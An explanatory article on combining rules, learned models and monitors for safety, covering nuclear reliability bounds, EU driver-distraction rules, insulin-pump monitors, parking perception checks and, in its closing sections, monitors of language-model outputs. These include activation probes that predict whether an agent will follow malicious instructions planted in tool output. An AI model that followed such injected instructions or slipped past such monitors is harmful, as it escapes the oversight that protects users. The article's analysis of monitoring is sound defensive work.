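In one situation, engineers can multiply two probabilities without assuming that the layers fail independently. A co-author of the 2012 paper thought of it while working on Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station with two systems that can each shut down the reactor on their own. The main system has about 100,000 lines of code, and nobody could plausibly claim that it was free of faults. The other is hard-wired and much simpler.

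Littlewood and Rushby call the complex system channel A and the simple one channel B. A demand is an occasion when the reactor needs to shut down. Let p_A be the probability that A fails on a randomly chosen demand, and p_B the probability that B is imperfect, meaning that there is at least one demand on which it would fail. They proved that

P(both fail on a random demand) ≤ p_A × p_B.

The proof is short:

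1. The whole system fails only if A and B both fail.
2. B can fail only if it is imperfect, so the probability is at most that of "A fails and B is imperfect".
3. Whether B is imperfect is a fixed fact about its design, which is the same for every demand. Once p_A is known, it gives no further information about whether A fails on this one.
4. The two probabilities therefore multiply.

The third step works because B's imperfection does not change from one demand to the next. It would not work with B's failure rate, because a hard demand makes both channels more likely to fail. The bound is also cautious, since it treats an imperfect B as failing every time A does.

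If A fails on one demand in 1,000 and there is a 1% chance that B is imperfect, the system fails on at most one demand in 100,000. In practice nobody knows p_A and p_B exactly, and doubts about one can spread to the other. If A fails in testing because its developers misunderstood the requirements, B's developers may have misunderstood them too. Littlewood and Rushby therefore add a probability C that some common fault defeats both channels:

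P(system fails) ≤ C + (1 − C) × P_A × P_B,

where P_A and P_B are the assessors' estimates in the absence of such a fault. They suggest 1 in 100,000 as a cautious value for C, which doubles the result in the example to about 2 in 100,000. If engineers then improved both channels until each estimate was 1 in 10,000, the product would fall to 1 in 100 million, but the total would stay at about 1 in 100,000 because of C.

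The lorry's buzzer rule cannot serve as channel B. It is certain to miss some dangers, such as the drowsy driver whose eyes stay open, so p_B is 1 and the bound equals the risk model's miss rate. The rule may still catch many dangers, but the bound does not reflect them. A support check has the same problem, because some dangerous images will always look familiar. A braking rule with its own distance sensor is a better candidate, provided it covers every hazard in question. Even then, Littlewood and Rushby apply perfection only to a monitor's implementation. Engineers still have to estimate, as a reliability, how well the measured quantity reflects the real danger, because that varies from case to case.

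A later version relaxes the demand for perfection. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2017), in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand*, call a channel quasi-perfect if its failure rate is below some tiny value ε. If p_B is now the probability that B is not quasi-perfect, the bound becomes

ε(1 − p_B) + p_A × p_B.

For a reactor expected to face 100 demands in its lifetime, an ε of 1 in 10,000 gives about a 99% chance that B never fails. With this ε and the earlier values of p_A and p_B, the bound is about 11 in 100,000. That is eleven times the bound for a possibly perfect channel, and almost all of it comes from ε.

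None of these bounds covers false alarms, which even a perfect channel can raise if its designers gave it the wrong condition to check. In 1997, the pilots of American Airlines Flight 903 were trying to recover from a series of stalls when their instrument displays went blank. A monitor had received roll rates above 40 degrees per second, which its designers considered physically implausible, so it treated them as a sign of a faulty data connection and triggered a reset. The readings were correct. The monitor worked as specified, but it raised a false alarm in the kind of emergency that produces extreme readings.

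## How do driver-monitoring systems combine the three?

On Flight 903, a fixed limit failed because its designers had misjudged which readings were possible. Driver-monitoring systems also apply fixed limits, usually to readings that a learned model has estimated. EU law has required one such system, a distraction warning, in all new cars and vans since 7 July 2026, according to the European Commission's *Safer cars, safer roads* (2026). Norman (2026), in *EU mandates driver distraction warning tech in cars*, reports that the requirement also covers trucks and buses, so the haulage firm's next lorry will have the warning. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/1188* (European Commission, 2026) amended the separate provisions for small-series and special-purpose vehicles.

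### A fixed rule on an estimated gaze

The European Commission's *Annexes to the Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/...* (2023) set out the technical requirements. They do not prescribe how a system finds the driver's gaze, but manufacturers usually use a camera and a learned model that locates the face and eyes. The system then checks whether the gaze falls in a zone called Area 3. Area 3 is roughly everything more than 30 degrees below the driver's eye level, except the windows, a ten-degree margin around them, and anything more than 55 degrees to the left or right. A phone in the driver's lap and most of the dashboard controls are in Area 3.

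The rule itself fits in a few lines:

```
if speed >= 50 km/h: limit = 3.5 seconds
else if speed >= 20 km/h: limit = 6 seconds
if the situation is "non-nominal": limit = limit + 1.5 seconds
if the gaze has stayed in Area 3 for the limit: warn
```

These are the latest permitted times. A car travels 49 metres in the 3.5 seconds allowed at 50 km/h, but 82 metres in the six seconds allowed at 49 km/h. Manufacturers may apply the shorter limit at lower speeds, which would remove this jump.

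The timer must not restart because of a brief fluctuation in the gaze estimate. The manufacturer decides how long an interruption must last to restart it, with a minimum of 50 milliseconds, about the duration of a rapid eye movement. A driver who repeatedly looks down for three seconds and up for one can therefore restart the timer each time and spend three-quarters of a journey looking down without triggering the rule. A driver who stares at a shop through the side window doesn't trigger it either, because the window is outside Area 3. Manufacturers may add warnings for such behaviour, but the law doesn't require them to.

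If another system is already warning of imminent danger, the car may also suppress the distraction warning until that danger has passed, but it must keep monitoring the driver.

### What the law requires when the camera cannot see

In a "non-nominal" situation, something about the driver, the vehicle or the surroundings affects the system, but the manufacturer has documented the situation as within the system's limits. The law then allows an extra 1.5 seconds before the warning, so the warning comes later when the gaze estimate is worse, although looking down is just as dangerous. The extra time helps with brief errors, but not with lasting ones such as those caused by glasses.

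The failure warning is the closest thing to a support check. The system must test itself before it starts, and it must show a constant visual signal if something blocks the sensor for more than a short time. The only blockage every system must recognise is one where the sensor measures no light at all, and a fixed brightness threshold would be enough to detect that.

The failure signal is optional for temporary problems. When too little of the face is visible for the system to work properly, the manufacturer must tell drivers about the limitation, but can do so in writing, so a sentence in the handbook about wraparound sunglasses could be enough. The law does not require a general OOD check, so a system need not detect when it is producing a confident but wrong gaze estimate from an unfamiliar face.

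The approval test is unlikely to reveal this weakness. It needs only one test driver, who by default wears no glasses, hat or mask and has no facial hair except eyebrows. Manufacturers can choose to allow any of these. They must also submit results from repeated tests with human drivers, showing that the system works for a representative part of the driving population. But this evidence has to hold only within the limitations the manufacturer has declared.

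In the test, the driver looks at up to 14 places in the cabin, such as each knee, the gear shifter and the infotainment screen, once at 20–35 km/h and once at 50–65 km/h. If no warning comes in time, the testers repeat that place up to two more times, with the driver doing something different each time. The system fails only if it misses all three attempts at the same place and speed.

If a system misses one gaze in five at random, the chance of three misses in a row is 0.2³, or 0.8%. The chance that it avoids this in all 28 combinations of place and speed, and so passes, is 0.992²⁸, or about 80%. The test is better at exposing a place the system never recognises, because retesting does not help the system there.

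The test counts only misses, but a system that warned constantly could not complete it, because each measurement begins after the system has classified the driver as attentive for 15 seconds. The European Commission also tells designers to minimise false positives, but sets no maximum rate.

Designers are also limited in what they can do about false alarms because the system may use camera images but may not identify the driver. Personal thresholds, which helped in Ersoy's experiments, would therefore probably have to be measured again on each journey. The law allows up to a minute of driving at 20 km/h or more for calibration.

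### Drowsiness has to be inferred

Looking down for 3.5 seconds is a hazard that a system can measure fairly directly, but drowsiness is a state it has to infer, so no timer can define it. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1341* (2021) instead defines drowsiness by how sleepy people say they are, using the Karolinska Sleepiness Scale. The scale runs from 1 ("extremely alert") to 9 ("very sleepy, great effort to keep awake, fighting sleep"). A system must warn at level 8 ("sleepy, some effort to keep awake") and may warn at level 7.

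The regulation requires evidence from how the vehicle is driven. It suggests looking for fewer small steering corrections and more large, fast ones, or for more wandering within the lane. Manufacturers may use other measures, including physiological ones, only as a supplement. Steering evidence is useful in the lorry because the steering sensor does not depend on the cabin camera. But steering is a poor guide to a driver's state in town, and the system is required to switch on only above 70 km/h. It must work at least on multi-lane roads with visible lane markings.

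Testers cannot program a machine to become drowsy, so the manufacturer runs a trial with people:

1. At least ten participants learn the scale and then drive, on a road or in a simulator.
2. About every five minutes, they rate their own sleepiness. This interval is not required until someone first reports level 6 or above.
3. A warning counts as a detection if the rating just before or just after it is 7 or higher.
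4. If a participant's rating rises to the system's threshold and no warning comes, that normally counts as a miss.
5. The manufacturer calculates the share of drowsy episodes detected for each participant, then averages the shares.

The regulation recommends muting the warnings during the trial so that they do not wake participants before the next rating. Otherwise, a warning could change the outcome used to judge it.

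The scoring favours the manufacturer in another way. Suppose ten participants rate themselves 7, then 8, then 7 again, and the system warns four of them. Those four count as detections. If the test continues for the other six, their return to level 7 means they count as "true negatives" instead of misses, so they do not reduce the system's sensitivity. If they had fallen to level 6, their data would be excluded. A rating that jumps up and down may be unreliable, which is a reason to discount the misses, but the scoring does not discount detections for the same reason.

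Manufacturers may also use other measures of drowsiness as the reference, including brain recordings, video ratings by at least three sleep experts, and the percentage of time the eyelids are closed. Eyelid closure would be a poor reference for a monitor that itself relies on it, because both would be wrong in the same cases.

A system passes if its average sensitivity exceeds 40%, or 35% in an open-road trial. It can therefore gain approval even if it misses more than half of drowsy episodes. It can also pass if a statistical test shows that its sensitivity is above 20% for about 95% of participants, or above 17.5% in an open-road trial. The European Commission prefers this test because it gives some protection to people for whom the system works badly. The Commission says the thresholds are low because the technology is immature and drowsiness affects people in different ways.

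Ten participants are too few to tell good systems from bad ones. If each participant contributes one episode, a system must detect at least five of the ten to exceed 40% sensitivity. A system with a true sensitivity of 30% would do so by chance about 15% of the time, and one with a true sensitivity of 50% would fail to about 38% of the time.

The acceptance criteria set no limit on false alarms. A timer that sounded every five minutes would score 100% on sensitivity. It would not be approved, because it would not analyse the driving, but a real system with a very low threshold could sound almost as indiscriminately. Drivers can switch off the warnings, but they come back on the next time the vehicle starts.

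### UN rules and Euro NCAP's wider tests

These requirements are spreading beyond the EU. In March 2026, the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a UN body, adopted two regulations based on the EU texts, each by 35 votes to none. Regulation 182 covers drowsiness warnings (GlobalAutoRegs, *Driver Drowsiness and Attention Warning (DDAW) System*, 2026), and Regulation 183 covers distraction warnings (GlobalAutoRegs, *Advanced Driver Distraction Warning (ADDW) systems*, 2026). As of June, they were expected to enter into force on 20 October 2026 (GlobalAutoRegs, *Status and entry-into-force of UN Regulation proposals*, 2026).

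Euro NCAP asks for more than the law requires. Version 1.2 of its protocol, from July 2026, gives up to 25 points for driver monitoring. It counts a total of ten seconds of looking away within any 30 seconds as distraction, which covers a driver who keeps glancing down and up. A driver who alternates three seconds down with one second up would reach that limit after 13 seconds. The protocol also gives points for detecting a phone held up in front of the windscreen, which the EU's Area 3 leaves out.

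Euro NCAP again uses fixed times for sleep. Eyes closed for one to two seconds count as a microsleep, three seconds as sleep, and six seconds as a sign that the driver is unresponsive. Systems still have to infer drowsiness, and must detect it no later than level 8 on the Karolinska scale.

The protocol also connects the driver's state to the car's other safety systems. When the driver has looked away for at most one second, the forward collision warning or automatic brakes must act at least 0.2 seconds earlier than for an attentive driver. At 80 km/h, this gives the car another 4.4 metres. An error in the gaze estimate changes only the timing of the response, since the brakes still activate only when there is an obstacle ahead. This makes it safer to act on an uncertain estimate than if the estimate could trigger braking by itself.

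In each warning and intervention test, Euro NCAP's testers also make the driver harder to see with a randomly chosen cap, brimless hat, face mask or pair of dark sunglasses. The monitor has to keep working with the face mask. It is allowed to stop working with dark glasses, a hat, a long fringe or thick eyelash make-up if it tells the driver. This is a support check for a list of known problems, and it does not cover any others.

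| | EU distraction warning | EU drowsiness warning | Euro NCAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers it | Looking down for 3.5 or 6 seconds | Estimated sleepiness at level 8, or optionally 7 | Gaze and eye-closure times, and estimated impairment |
| Face or sensor hidden | Failure signal for a dark sensor; written information may cover the rest | Failure signal for lasting obstruction | Keep working or notify the driver, depending on the obstruction |
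| Evidence of detection | No place missed three times at the same speed | Average sensitivity above 40%, or an alternative test | Manufacturer's data and spot checks |
| Limit on false alarms | None | None | Suggested rates and a check on public roads |

Euro NCAP's *Driver Monitoring Dossier Guidance* (2025) gives numbers that the EU criteria lack. For long distractions, it suggests at most one false alert in 20 hours and detection rates of 80% for most kinds of movement, though it describes these figures as indicative, not as pass criteria. For drowsiness, it suggests one false alert every two hours and a detection rate of only 40%.

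The guidance recommends some false-alert rates that are too low to confirm with the amount of data it proposes, which is 60 to 200 hours of ordinary driving. For an unresponsive driver, where the car may stop by itself, the recommended rate is one false alert in 1,000 hours. Even 200 hours without a false alert would show only that the rate is probably below one in 67 hours. A manufacturer would need about 3,000 hours without a false alert to show, with 95% confidence, that it met the target.

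The suggested rates are also averages over all driving hours. The guidance's example dataset for false alerts includes only one person with an eyelid opening of 6 to 8 millimetres, who cannot represent everyone with narrow eyes.

Euro NCAP's tester also notes irrelevant alerts during a drive on public roads, such as a distraction warning when the driver is looking at the road. If drivers are likely to find a feature seriously annoying, Euro NCAP may withhold or withdraw its points. This is the only one of these checks in which a manufacturer can lose points for false alarms on a real road, although there is no fixed limit on how many are allowed.

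### A monitor that can withhold its answer

*Risk-Aware Selective Multimodal Driver Monitoring with Driver-State World Modeling* (Qiu, Chi and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that estimates whether its own output is correct, which none of these rules requires. A small network combines cabin video with heart rate and skin conductance, and classifies the demand on the driver as low or high. It takes about three milliseconds per sample.

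A second learned model, the gate, then estimates the probability that the first answer is right. Its inputs include the network's confidence, the quality of the heart and skin signals, and whether a version that uses only video gives a different answer. If the probability is high enough, the system accepts the answer. Otherwise it normally abstains, which the researchers treat as a call for a cautious intervention. They chose the threshold on separate data to maximise a score that penalises errors, abstaining and delay, with the largest error penalty for missing a high-demand case.

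The gate is a failure predictor, not a support check, because nothing in it measures whether the driver resembles those in the training data.

Without the gate, the network labelled 17.37% of high-demand cases as low. With it, such unsafe misses fell to an average of 5.27% over four training runs. But the system also abstained on 12.72% of high-demand cases:

| Share of high-demand cases | Without the gate | With the gate |
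|---|---|---|
| Labelled "low" | 17.37% | 5.27% |
| No answer | 0% | 12.72% |
| Correctly labelled "high" | 82.63% | 82.01% |

The system abstained on most of the cases it had previously got wrong, but it recognised no more high-demand cases than before. Abstaining is an improvement only if it triggers a useful response. Drivers in those cases gain some protection if the car makes its brakes more sensitive, but may gain very little if it only shows a notice.

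The gate is still much better than abstaining at random, so it has learned something about where the network fails. When Qiu and colleagues made other methods abstain as often as the gate, unsafe misses were 14.67% with random abstention and 10.27% with a threshold on the network's confidence.

Abstaining on drivers who are fine is also a problem. The paper's figures imply that the gate withheld an answer on about 39% of low-demand cases. This hardly affects the overall results because 89% of the test cases were high-demand. If only 10% were high-demand, and the gate behaved the same way within each group, the system would abstain about 37% of the time, and drivers would not put up with warnings that often.

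The large share of high-demand cases also makes it easy to avoid misses. A system that always output "high" would have no unsafe misses and would be wrong on only 11% of the test cases.

The network may also have learned little about drivers. The labels come from the driving scenario, and a simple model given only the scenario reached a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on low and high cases) of 90.89%, compared with 90.99% for the full network. Combining the network's scores with the scenario raised balanced accuracy to 92.39%, so the scores add a little information beyond the scenario.

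In a test with a related version of the network, the researchers replaced the signals from the extra heart and skin sensors with signals from the wrong moments or people, and the rate of unsafe misses barely changed. When they replaced the signals with zeros, the rate fell from 15.15% to 8.37%. Training with these signals had improved on a video-only network, but this version did better without them in use. A second sensor gives independent evidence only if the model makes good use of it, which engineers can check by disconnecting the sensor.

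Sending difficult cases to a larger model that interprets both images and text did not work either. That model took 8.6 seconds per case, more than twice the EU's 3.5-second limit, and missed 21.04% of high-demand cases, more than the small network did. In three of the four training runs, the gate learned never to use the larger model.

A threshold that gave a chosen level of risk on the validation data did not hold that level on test groups with different drivers and scenarios. The hardest cases were three different drivers, one each in scenarios meant to provoke anger, sadness and fear. Setting a separate threshold for each scenario raised unsafe misses from 7.21% to 7.55% for one version of the gate.

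Another version of the gate adds a model that projects the driver's state a few steps ahead and estimates whether the network is about to make a mistake. In one comparison, this reduced unsafe misses from 7.21% to 5.07%, while the share of high-demand cases either missed or left unanswered rose slightly, from 11.03% to 11.35%. In the worst groups, the gate had more unsafe misses with the forecast than without it (7.31% against 7.05%), so the forecast did not solve the problem of thresholds that were wrong for some drivers.

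### Unfamiliar behaviour and a simpler fallback

When Qiu and colleagues left whole scenarios out of training, balanced accuracy fell to 75%. They treat this as a stress test, because some of the omitted scenarios contained only one kind of label. Still, the drop suggests that a driver monitor needs some way to detect situations missing from its training data.

Some researchers train models to find unfamiliar behaviour directly. In 2021, Köpüklü, Zheng and colleagues published a dataset of cabin videos whose test set includes distracting actions absent from the training set. Their model learned to represent clips of normal driving as similar to one another and different from clips of distraction. It reached an AUROC of about 0.97.

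Such a detector serves a different purpose from the lorry's support check. A driver doing something new may be in danger, so an alarm can be the right response, whereas unfamiliar glasses call for a notice. A single score for "unusual" does not distinguish between these cases.

Openpilot, open-source driver-assistance software from the company comma.ai, takes a simpler approach. In its 2025 public code, a network estimates the direction of the driver's head and the uncertainty of that estimate. If the uncertainty stays high for about ten seconds, the software stops relying on the camera and instead checks whether the driver touches the steering wheel or otherwise operates the controls from time to time.

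The fallback uses a different sensor, so a blocked camera does not disable it, and the ten-second delay keeps brief spikes in the network's uncertainty from triggering the switch. But the switch will not happen if the network is wrong while its uncertainty is low. The fallback also allows more time before the final alarm, which sounds after about 30 seconds without touching the controls, compared with about 11 seconds of distraction when the camera is in use.

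### Evidence from the road

Touching the wheel is weak evidence of attention, because a driver can rest a hand on it while looking at a phone. In a fatal 2018 crash in Mountain View, California, a Tesla using its Autopilot system steered into a damaged highway barrier. The US National Transportation Safety Board concluded that the driver was probably distracted by a game on his phone. Autopilot monitored drivers through the force they applied to the steering wheel, which the investigators judged a poor substitute for measuring their attention.

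In March 2024, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research body funded by insurers, rated the safeguards on 14 systems that steer and control speed under a driver's supervision. It rated 11 poor, two marginal and one acceptable. The ratings covered more than monitoring, including how the car gets the driver's attention and what it does if the driver doesn't respond. They therefore show that many overall designs had gaps, but not how many crashes better monitoring would prevent.

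The complaints from drivers with narrow eyes are evidence of the opposite error, but they do not show how common it is, because nobody knows how many similar drivers had no trouble or did not complain.

Impairment by alcohol or drugs is even harder to test for. Euro NCAP's 2026 protocols introduced dedicated points for detecting it, according to the European Transport Safety Council's *Euro NCAP*. A system can earn two points, but the Euro NCAP guidance doesn't define the expected detection rate. The suggested limit on false alerts is one every two hours, the same as for drowsiness, because the car responds to both conditions in the same way.

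A 2021 US law requires the road-safety regulator to mandate technology in new cars that passively detects an impaired driver and can prevent or limit the car's operation. The regulator asked for public comments in January 2024 but missed the law's November 2024 deadline for a final rule. One false alert every two hours may be tolerable when the system responds with a chime and more sensitive brakes, but that rate would be far too high for a system that can stop a sober driver from setting off.

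## How are the layers combined in medicine, automated driving and language-model services?

People will accept more false alarms when the system has a safe fallback. A car moving slowly through a car park can stop, and a chatbot can withhold an answer. An insulin pump has no such fallback, because both giving and withholding insulin can harm the patient.

### Insulin pumps

An artificial pancreas treats type 1 diabetes with a glucose sensor, an insulin pump and a controller that chooses a dose every five minutes. *KnowSafe* (Zhou, Kouzel and colleagues, 2023) presents a monitor that corrects dangerous doses before the pump delivers them. The paper compares this monitor with rules alone and learned models alone on the same simulated faults, counting blood glucose below 70 or above 180 mg/dL as a hazard.

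The rules use the glucose level, its rate of change and the amount of insulin still active in the body. One rule calls for more insulin if glucose is above target and rising while active insulin is low and falling. Another stops insulin when glucose drops below a limit. Most of the rules specify whether to give more or less insulin, but not how much.

KnowSafe, the combined monitor, works in three stages:

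1. Two networks forecast glucose, one for the next 30 minutes and the other for the next two hours.
2. If a forecast enters the hazardous range, a planner looks for a gradual route back to the target range. It rejects steps that a body could not follow, such as a fall of more than 5 mg/dL in five minutes.
3. Another network converts the route into insulin doses.

Medical knowledge also enters through the training of the networks, which minimises

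η × prediction error + (1 − η) × penalty for breaking the rules,

where η is a weight between 0 and 1. A penalty makes rule-breaking outputs rarer but doesn't exclude them. KnowSafe therefore gives up the guarantee that a separate rule would provide by checking every dose.

The researchers simulated 17,640 nights with faults such as a frozen glucose reading or an insulin output stuck at zero. Without a monitor, 6,545 of these nights became hazardous, and the researchers reran them with each monitor design. Glucose below 54 mg/dL counts as severely low.

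| Monitor | Hazards prevented | Nights with glucose below 54 mg/dL |
|---|---|---|
| Rules alone | 50.9% | 370 |
| Forecasts and planner, without the rules | 52.7% | 66 |
| One network that replaces suspect doses | 85.4% | 39 |
| KnowSafe | 92.8% | 0 |

The paper's main comparison is between KnowSafe and the first two designs, though the single network is a much stronger baseline. But of the other 11,095 nights, which were safe without any monitor, the single network intervened on 96.9% and caused a new hazard on 21.3%. KnowSafe intervened on 5.4% and caused no new hazards.

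The rules seem to help mostly by improving the choice of dose rather than by detecting more hazards. Without them, the short-range forecasts missed only 0.8% of hazards in one simulator and 4.5% in the other, yet the monitor that used those forecasts prevented barely half. A version of KnowSafe that lacked the planner, but whose dosing network had learned from the rules, prevented 88.5%. A drowsiness alarm in the lorry can be useful even if the monitor cannot steer, but a correct alarm from an insulin pump may not help if the pump then gives the wrong dose.

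These results assume accurate glucose readings. Zhou and colleagues also ran a test with corrupted sensor readings, adding a check that compared the readings with a learned forecast. In that test, the share of hazards prevented fell to 88.7%. They trained separate networks for each simulated patient and left out meals and exercise.

In *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026) used eight methods to train controllers that recommend insulin and meals. Each controller learned from one simulated patient and then treated nine others. With seven of the methods, glucose was in range 83% to 89% of the time for the training patients but only 74% to 78% for the new ones.

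Their monitor applies different layers at different glucose levels. Below 60 mg/dL, a fixed rule gives carbohydrate and blocks insulin. At 80 or above, a learned model forecasts the effect of each proposed action, and the monitor makes risky actions less likely. Between 60 and 80, the monitor does nothing because forecast-based corrections had proved unstable there. The patient therefore depends on the controller alone between 60 and 70, which is already below the clinical limit.

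For type 2 patients with pumps, the monitor raised time in range by 2 to 14 percentage points, depending on the controller. For type 1 patients, the change ranged from a 0.2-point loss to an 8-point gain.

A monitor made only of fixed rules often did worse than no monitor. When glucose was high, it gave insulin and the level fell too far. It then recommended food, and the level climbed again. Each correction was reasonable by itself, but insulin acts slowly, so the corrections kept overshooting. The rules could still outperform the forecasting monitor when the controller was very poor, because the forecasting monitor mostly chooses among actions the controller already favours.

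Neither design has a support check that would recognise an unusual patient or day. Kwon and colleagues warn that an unannounced meal could invalidate their forecasts. *Detection of Deployment Operational Deviations for Safety and Security* (2026) treats such a meal as a departure from normal operation and proposes detecting it from sensor data. *Integrating Neural Differential Forecasting with Safe Reinforcement Learning for Blood Glucose Regulation* (2025) describes a controller that applies a conformal check and fixed limits to each dose. But the usual conformal guarantee would not cover a patient who differs from those in the calibration data.

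### AI-written clinical notes

Language models can also write clinical notes from a consultation, and a monitor has to detect facts the note leaves out. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) tested a checker that extracts facts from the consultation, looks for each one in the note, and flags the note if a critical fact is missing.

On a benchmark with specially constructed clean notes, the checker caught 24.6% of notes with omissions and flagged 2.7% of clean ones. On notes from real use, it caught 45 of 87 notes with verified omissions (51.7%) but flagged 39 of 174 notes with no finding (22.4%). Both rates rose, as they would with a lower threshold. The checker examined about 37 facts per note in both cases, but it judged an average of 2.0 facts absent from each real note and 1.1 from each benchmark note.

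If 1% of notes omit a critical fact, there would be 27 false alarms in every 1,000 notes at the benchmark rates. At the rates from real use, there would be 222, alongside about five correct alarms. Because omissions are rare, the change in rates leads to many false alarms for each correct one, but their rarity did not cause the change.

A gate can also be so strict that it rejects the reference notes used as its standard. *Verification Turns Capability Gaps into Routing Decisions* (2026) describes a gate that accepts a small model's note or escalates the case. When the researchers ran the reference notes through it, 99% passed on factual accuracy and 96% on structure, but only 32.4% passed every test. The main obstacle was the 90% completeness requirement, since the reference notes averaged 82.5%. A haulage firm could test its driver monitor in the same way, using recordings of drivers who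 are clearly awake.

### A car that parks itself

A self-parking car has a much easier fallback, which is to stop. *Simulation-based Safety Assurance for an AVP System incorporating Learning-Enabled Components* (Esen and Liao, 2023) describes a valet-parking system from the car-parts maker Denso. The driver leaves the car at the entrance, and it drives itself to a space. Its operational design domain excludes snow and ice and limits forward speed to 2.8 m/s (10 km/h). From that speed, with a half-second delay and braking at 7 m/s², the car stops within two metres.

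A learned detector lists the objects in the camera image, and a fixed rule applies the brakes if a pedestrian is too close. The rule cannot respond to an object the detector missed, so a monitor compares the detector's list with a second network's estimates of depth and motion. Fuzzy rules convert any disagreement into a risk level, and a separate safety layer stops the car if the risk is high.

Esen and Liao placed animals, which were absent from the detector's training images, in the simulated car park. The detector usually failed to recognise them, but the monitor's risk level rose and the car received the signal to stop. They do not report how often this worked.

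An independent cue, such as depth, can reveal an object that the detector was not trained to find. A detector trained to find particular kinds of object, such as people and cars, may draw no box around a cow. A depth network estimates how far away each part of the scene is. The cow is closer to the camera than the wall behind it, so it creates an edge in the depth map even if no network has learned what a cow is. A support check might only flag the image as unusual, whereas the depth map also shows where the obstacle is.

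Liao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *FuzzRisk*, tested a later version that uses depth without motion. It processes each image as follows:

1. A network estimates the distance D to every point in the image.
2. The software calculates 1/D, which makes nearby edges stand out. A small step in depth is 16 times as prominent at 5 metres as at 20.
3. It subtracts the average of many such maps, which removes the road just ahead, and draws a box around each remaining object.
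4. It matches these boxes with the detector's and measures their overlap and the relative difference in distance. An unmatched object gets the worst possible values, an overlap of 0 and a difference of 1.
5. It averages both measures over all the objects found in the depth map, and the fuzzy rules turn the averages into a risk between 0 and 1. Above 0.5, the car slows down.

In fuzzy rules, a condition can be partly true. For example, a distance difference of 0.4 might count as 60% "medium" and 40% "high". The output then blends the risks that the rules assign to each category, so it doesn't jump at the boundary between them.

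An optimiser chose the rules by fitting them to a target risk, which measures how badly the detector locates real objects. If the detector's box covers 80% of a pedestrian and places him at 12.5 metres when he is at 10, the target risk is 1 − 0.8 × (10/12.5) = 0.36. The rules are deterministic in use, but they come from data instead of a hazard analysis.

Liao and colleagues tested the depth method on real driving images, some with artificial rain, snow or noise added. The percentages below are calculated from their counts.

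| Conditions | Objects the detector missed but the depth method found | Objects the detector found and the depth method confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 30% | 75% |
| Rare objects | 42% | 68% |
| Sensor noise | 47% | 58% |
| Rain | 41% | 65% |
| Snow | 35% | 36% |
| Night | 30% | 19% |

The method recovered the largest shares of missed objects in noisy images and in scenes with rare objects, where a second check is most useful. At night it confirmed fewer than one in five of the objects the detector had found. Both networks use the same camera, so darkness could make both fail, even though an unfamiliar animal would not.

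In the parking simulations, the monitor avoided more than 80% of collisions. This is better than one might expect from the table, perhaps because the car moves slowly and the method works best on nearby objects, which appear in many successive images. But the paper does not report how often the car braked unnecessarily.

Averaging over objects is another weakness, because accurate detections partly hide a serious miss. If the depth map shows three parked cars that the detector located perfectly and one child that it missed, the average overlap is 0.75 and the average distance difference is 0.25. Using the worst object's values would prevent this, but a single spurious edge could then stop the car.

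In one test in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025), another learned fuzzy monitor had a safety gain of 0.0175, a residual hazard of 0.397 and an availability cost of 0.014. It therefore caught only about 4% of the dangerous errors. Rejecting the same number of cases at random would have given a safety gain of about 0.013.

### One threshold for a language model's answers

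A language model writes its answer piece by piece, so a monitor can stop a bad answer before it is complete. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) tested a simple monitor of this kind in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*. A second model, the verifier, scores the unfinished answer at each step for how likely it is to be correct or harmless. The monitor raises an alarm the first time the score falls below a threshold λ.

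Conformal risk control uses safe calibration answers to set λ so that false alarms stay within a limit, much as conformal calibration does for a support check. An answer counts as flagged if its score drops below λ at any step, so the extra steps in long answers do not push the false-alarm rate above the limit. As before, the guarantee requires exchangeability and holds on average over possible calibration sets. A stricter version makes the limit hold for all but a chosen share of those sets, but it catches fewer bad answers.

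The researchers compared this monitor with two versions of a more complex one, the e-valuator. The e-valuator trains a classifier for every step to estimate how many times as likely the scores so far are for a bad answer as for a good one. With false alarms limited to 5%, the basic version raises the alarm when this ratio reaches 20.

On mathematics problems, the simple thresholds flagged wrong answers about halfway through. The e-valuators caught more of them in some settings, but much later. The basic version also exceeded its false-alarm limits of 5% and 10% for one of the two models that wrote the answers. Its guarantee requires the true ratio, which the trained classifiers only estimate.

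Simple thresholds caught more harmful content on one dataset, and an e-valuator caught more on the other. The verifier seemed to matter more than the statistical method. A verifier trained for the first dataset caught nearly all the harmful answers. On the second, which contains conversations where people tried to provoke harmful answers, the general-purpose verifier Llama Guard caught fewer than 80%.

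Schirmer and colleagues also tried replacing the verifier with the answering model's confidence in its words, which takes almost no computation. In the mathematics test, with false alarms at about 30%, this caught about 50% of wrong answers, compared with over 90% for the verifier.

A service can instead limit misses by calibrating on unsafe answers, which the e-valuator doesn't allow. This causes more false alarms, and the researchers found many when they set a low limit on misses.

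### Reading a model's internal activations

A language model computes internal numbers, called activations, as it processes text. A small classifier, or probe, can use them to predict unsafe behaviour without running another large model. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, tested probe-based monitors in four settings. In the first two, the monitor also used information from the text.

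| What the monitor predicts | AUROC | Result with a 5% false-alarm target |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a request is high-stakes | 0.957 | Caught 64% |
| Whether the model will refuse | 0.935 | Caught 72% |
| Whether an agent will follow malicious instructions in a tool's output | 0.922 | Caught none of 38 cases |
| Whether an agent will behave unsafely in web tasks | 0.874 | Too few cases to set a threshold |

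A simple example shows how the third result can happen. Suppose 8% of safe cases score higher than every unsafe case, and the other 92% score lower than every unsafe case. The AUROC is 0.92, because an unsafe case outscores a safe one 92% of the time. But any threshold that flags at most 5% of safe cases is above every unsafe score, so it catches no unsafe cases. AUROC averages over all the safe cases, while the threshold needed for a low false-alarm rate depends on the few that score highest.

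The thresholds intended to give 10% false alarms also transferred badly in this setting, giving 18.7% to 20.0% on the test cases. Gao considers the test too small for firm conclusions because it had fewer than the 40 unsafe cases the plan required.

The fourth monitor had only 23 independent safe cases for calibration. At 95% confidence, a 5% limit needs 59 cases and a 10% limit needs 29, so 23 is too few for either. Gao's procedure does not set a threshold when there are too few cases.

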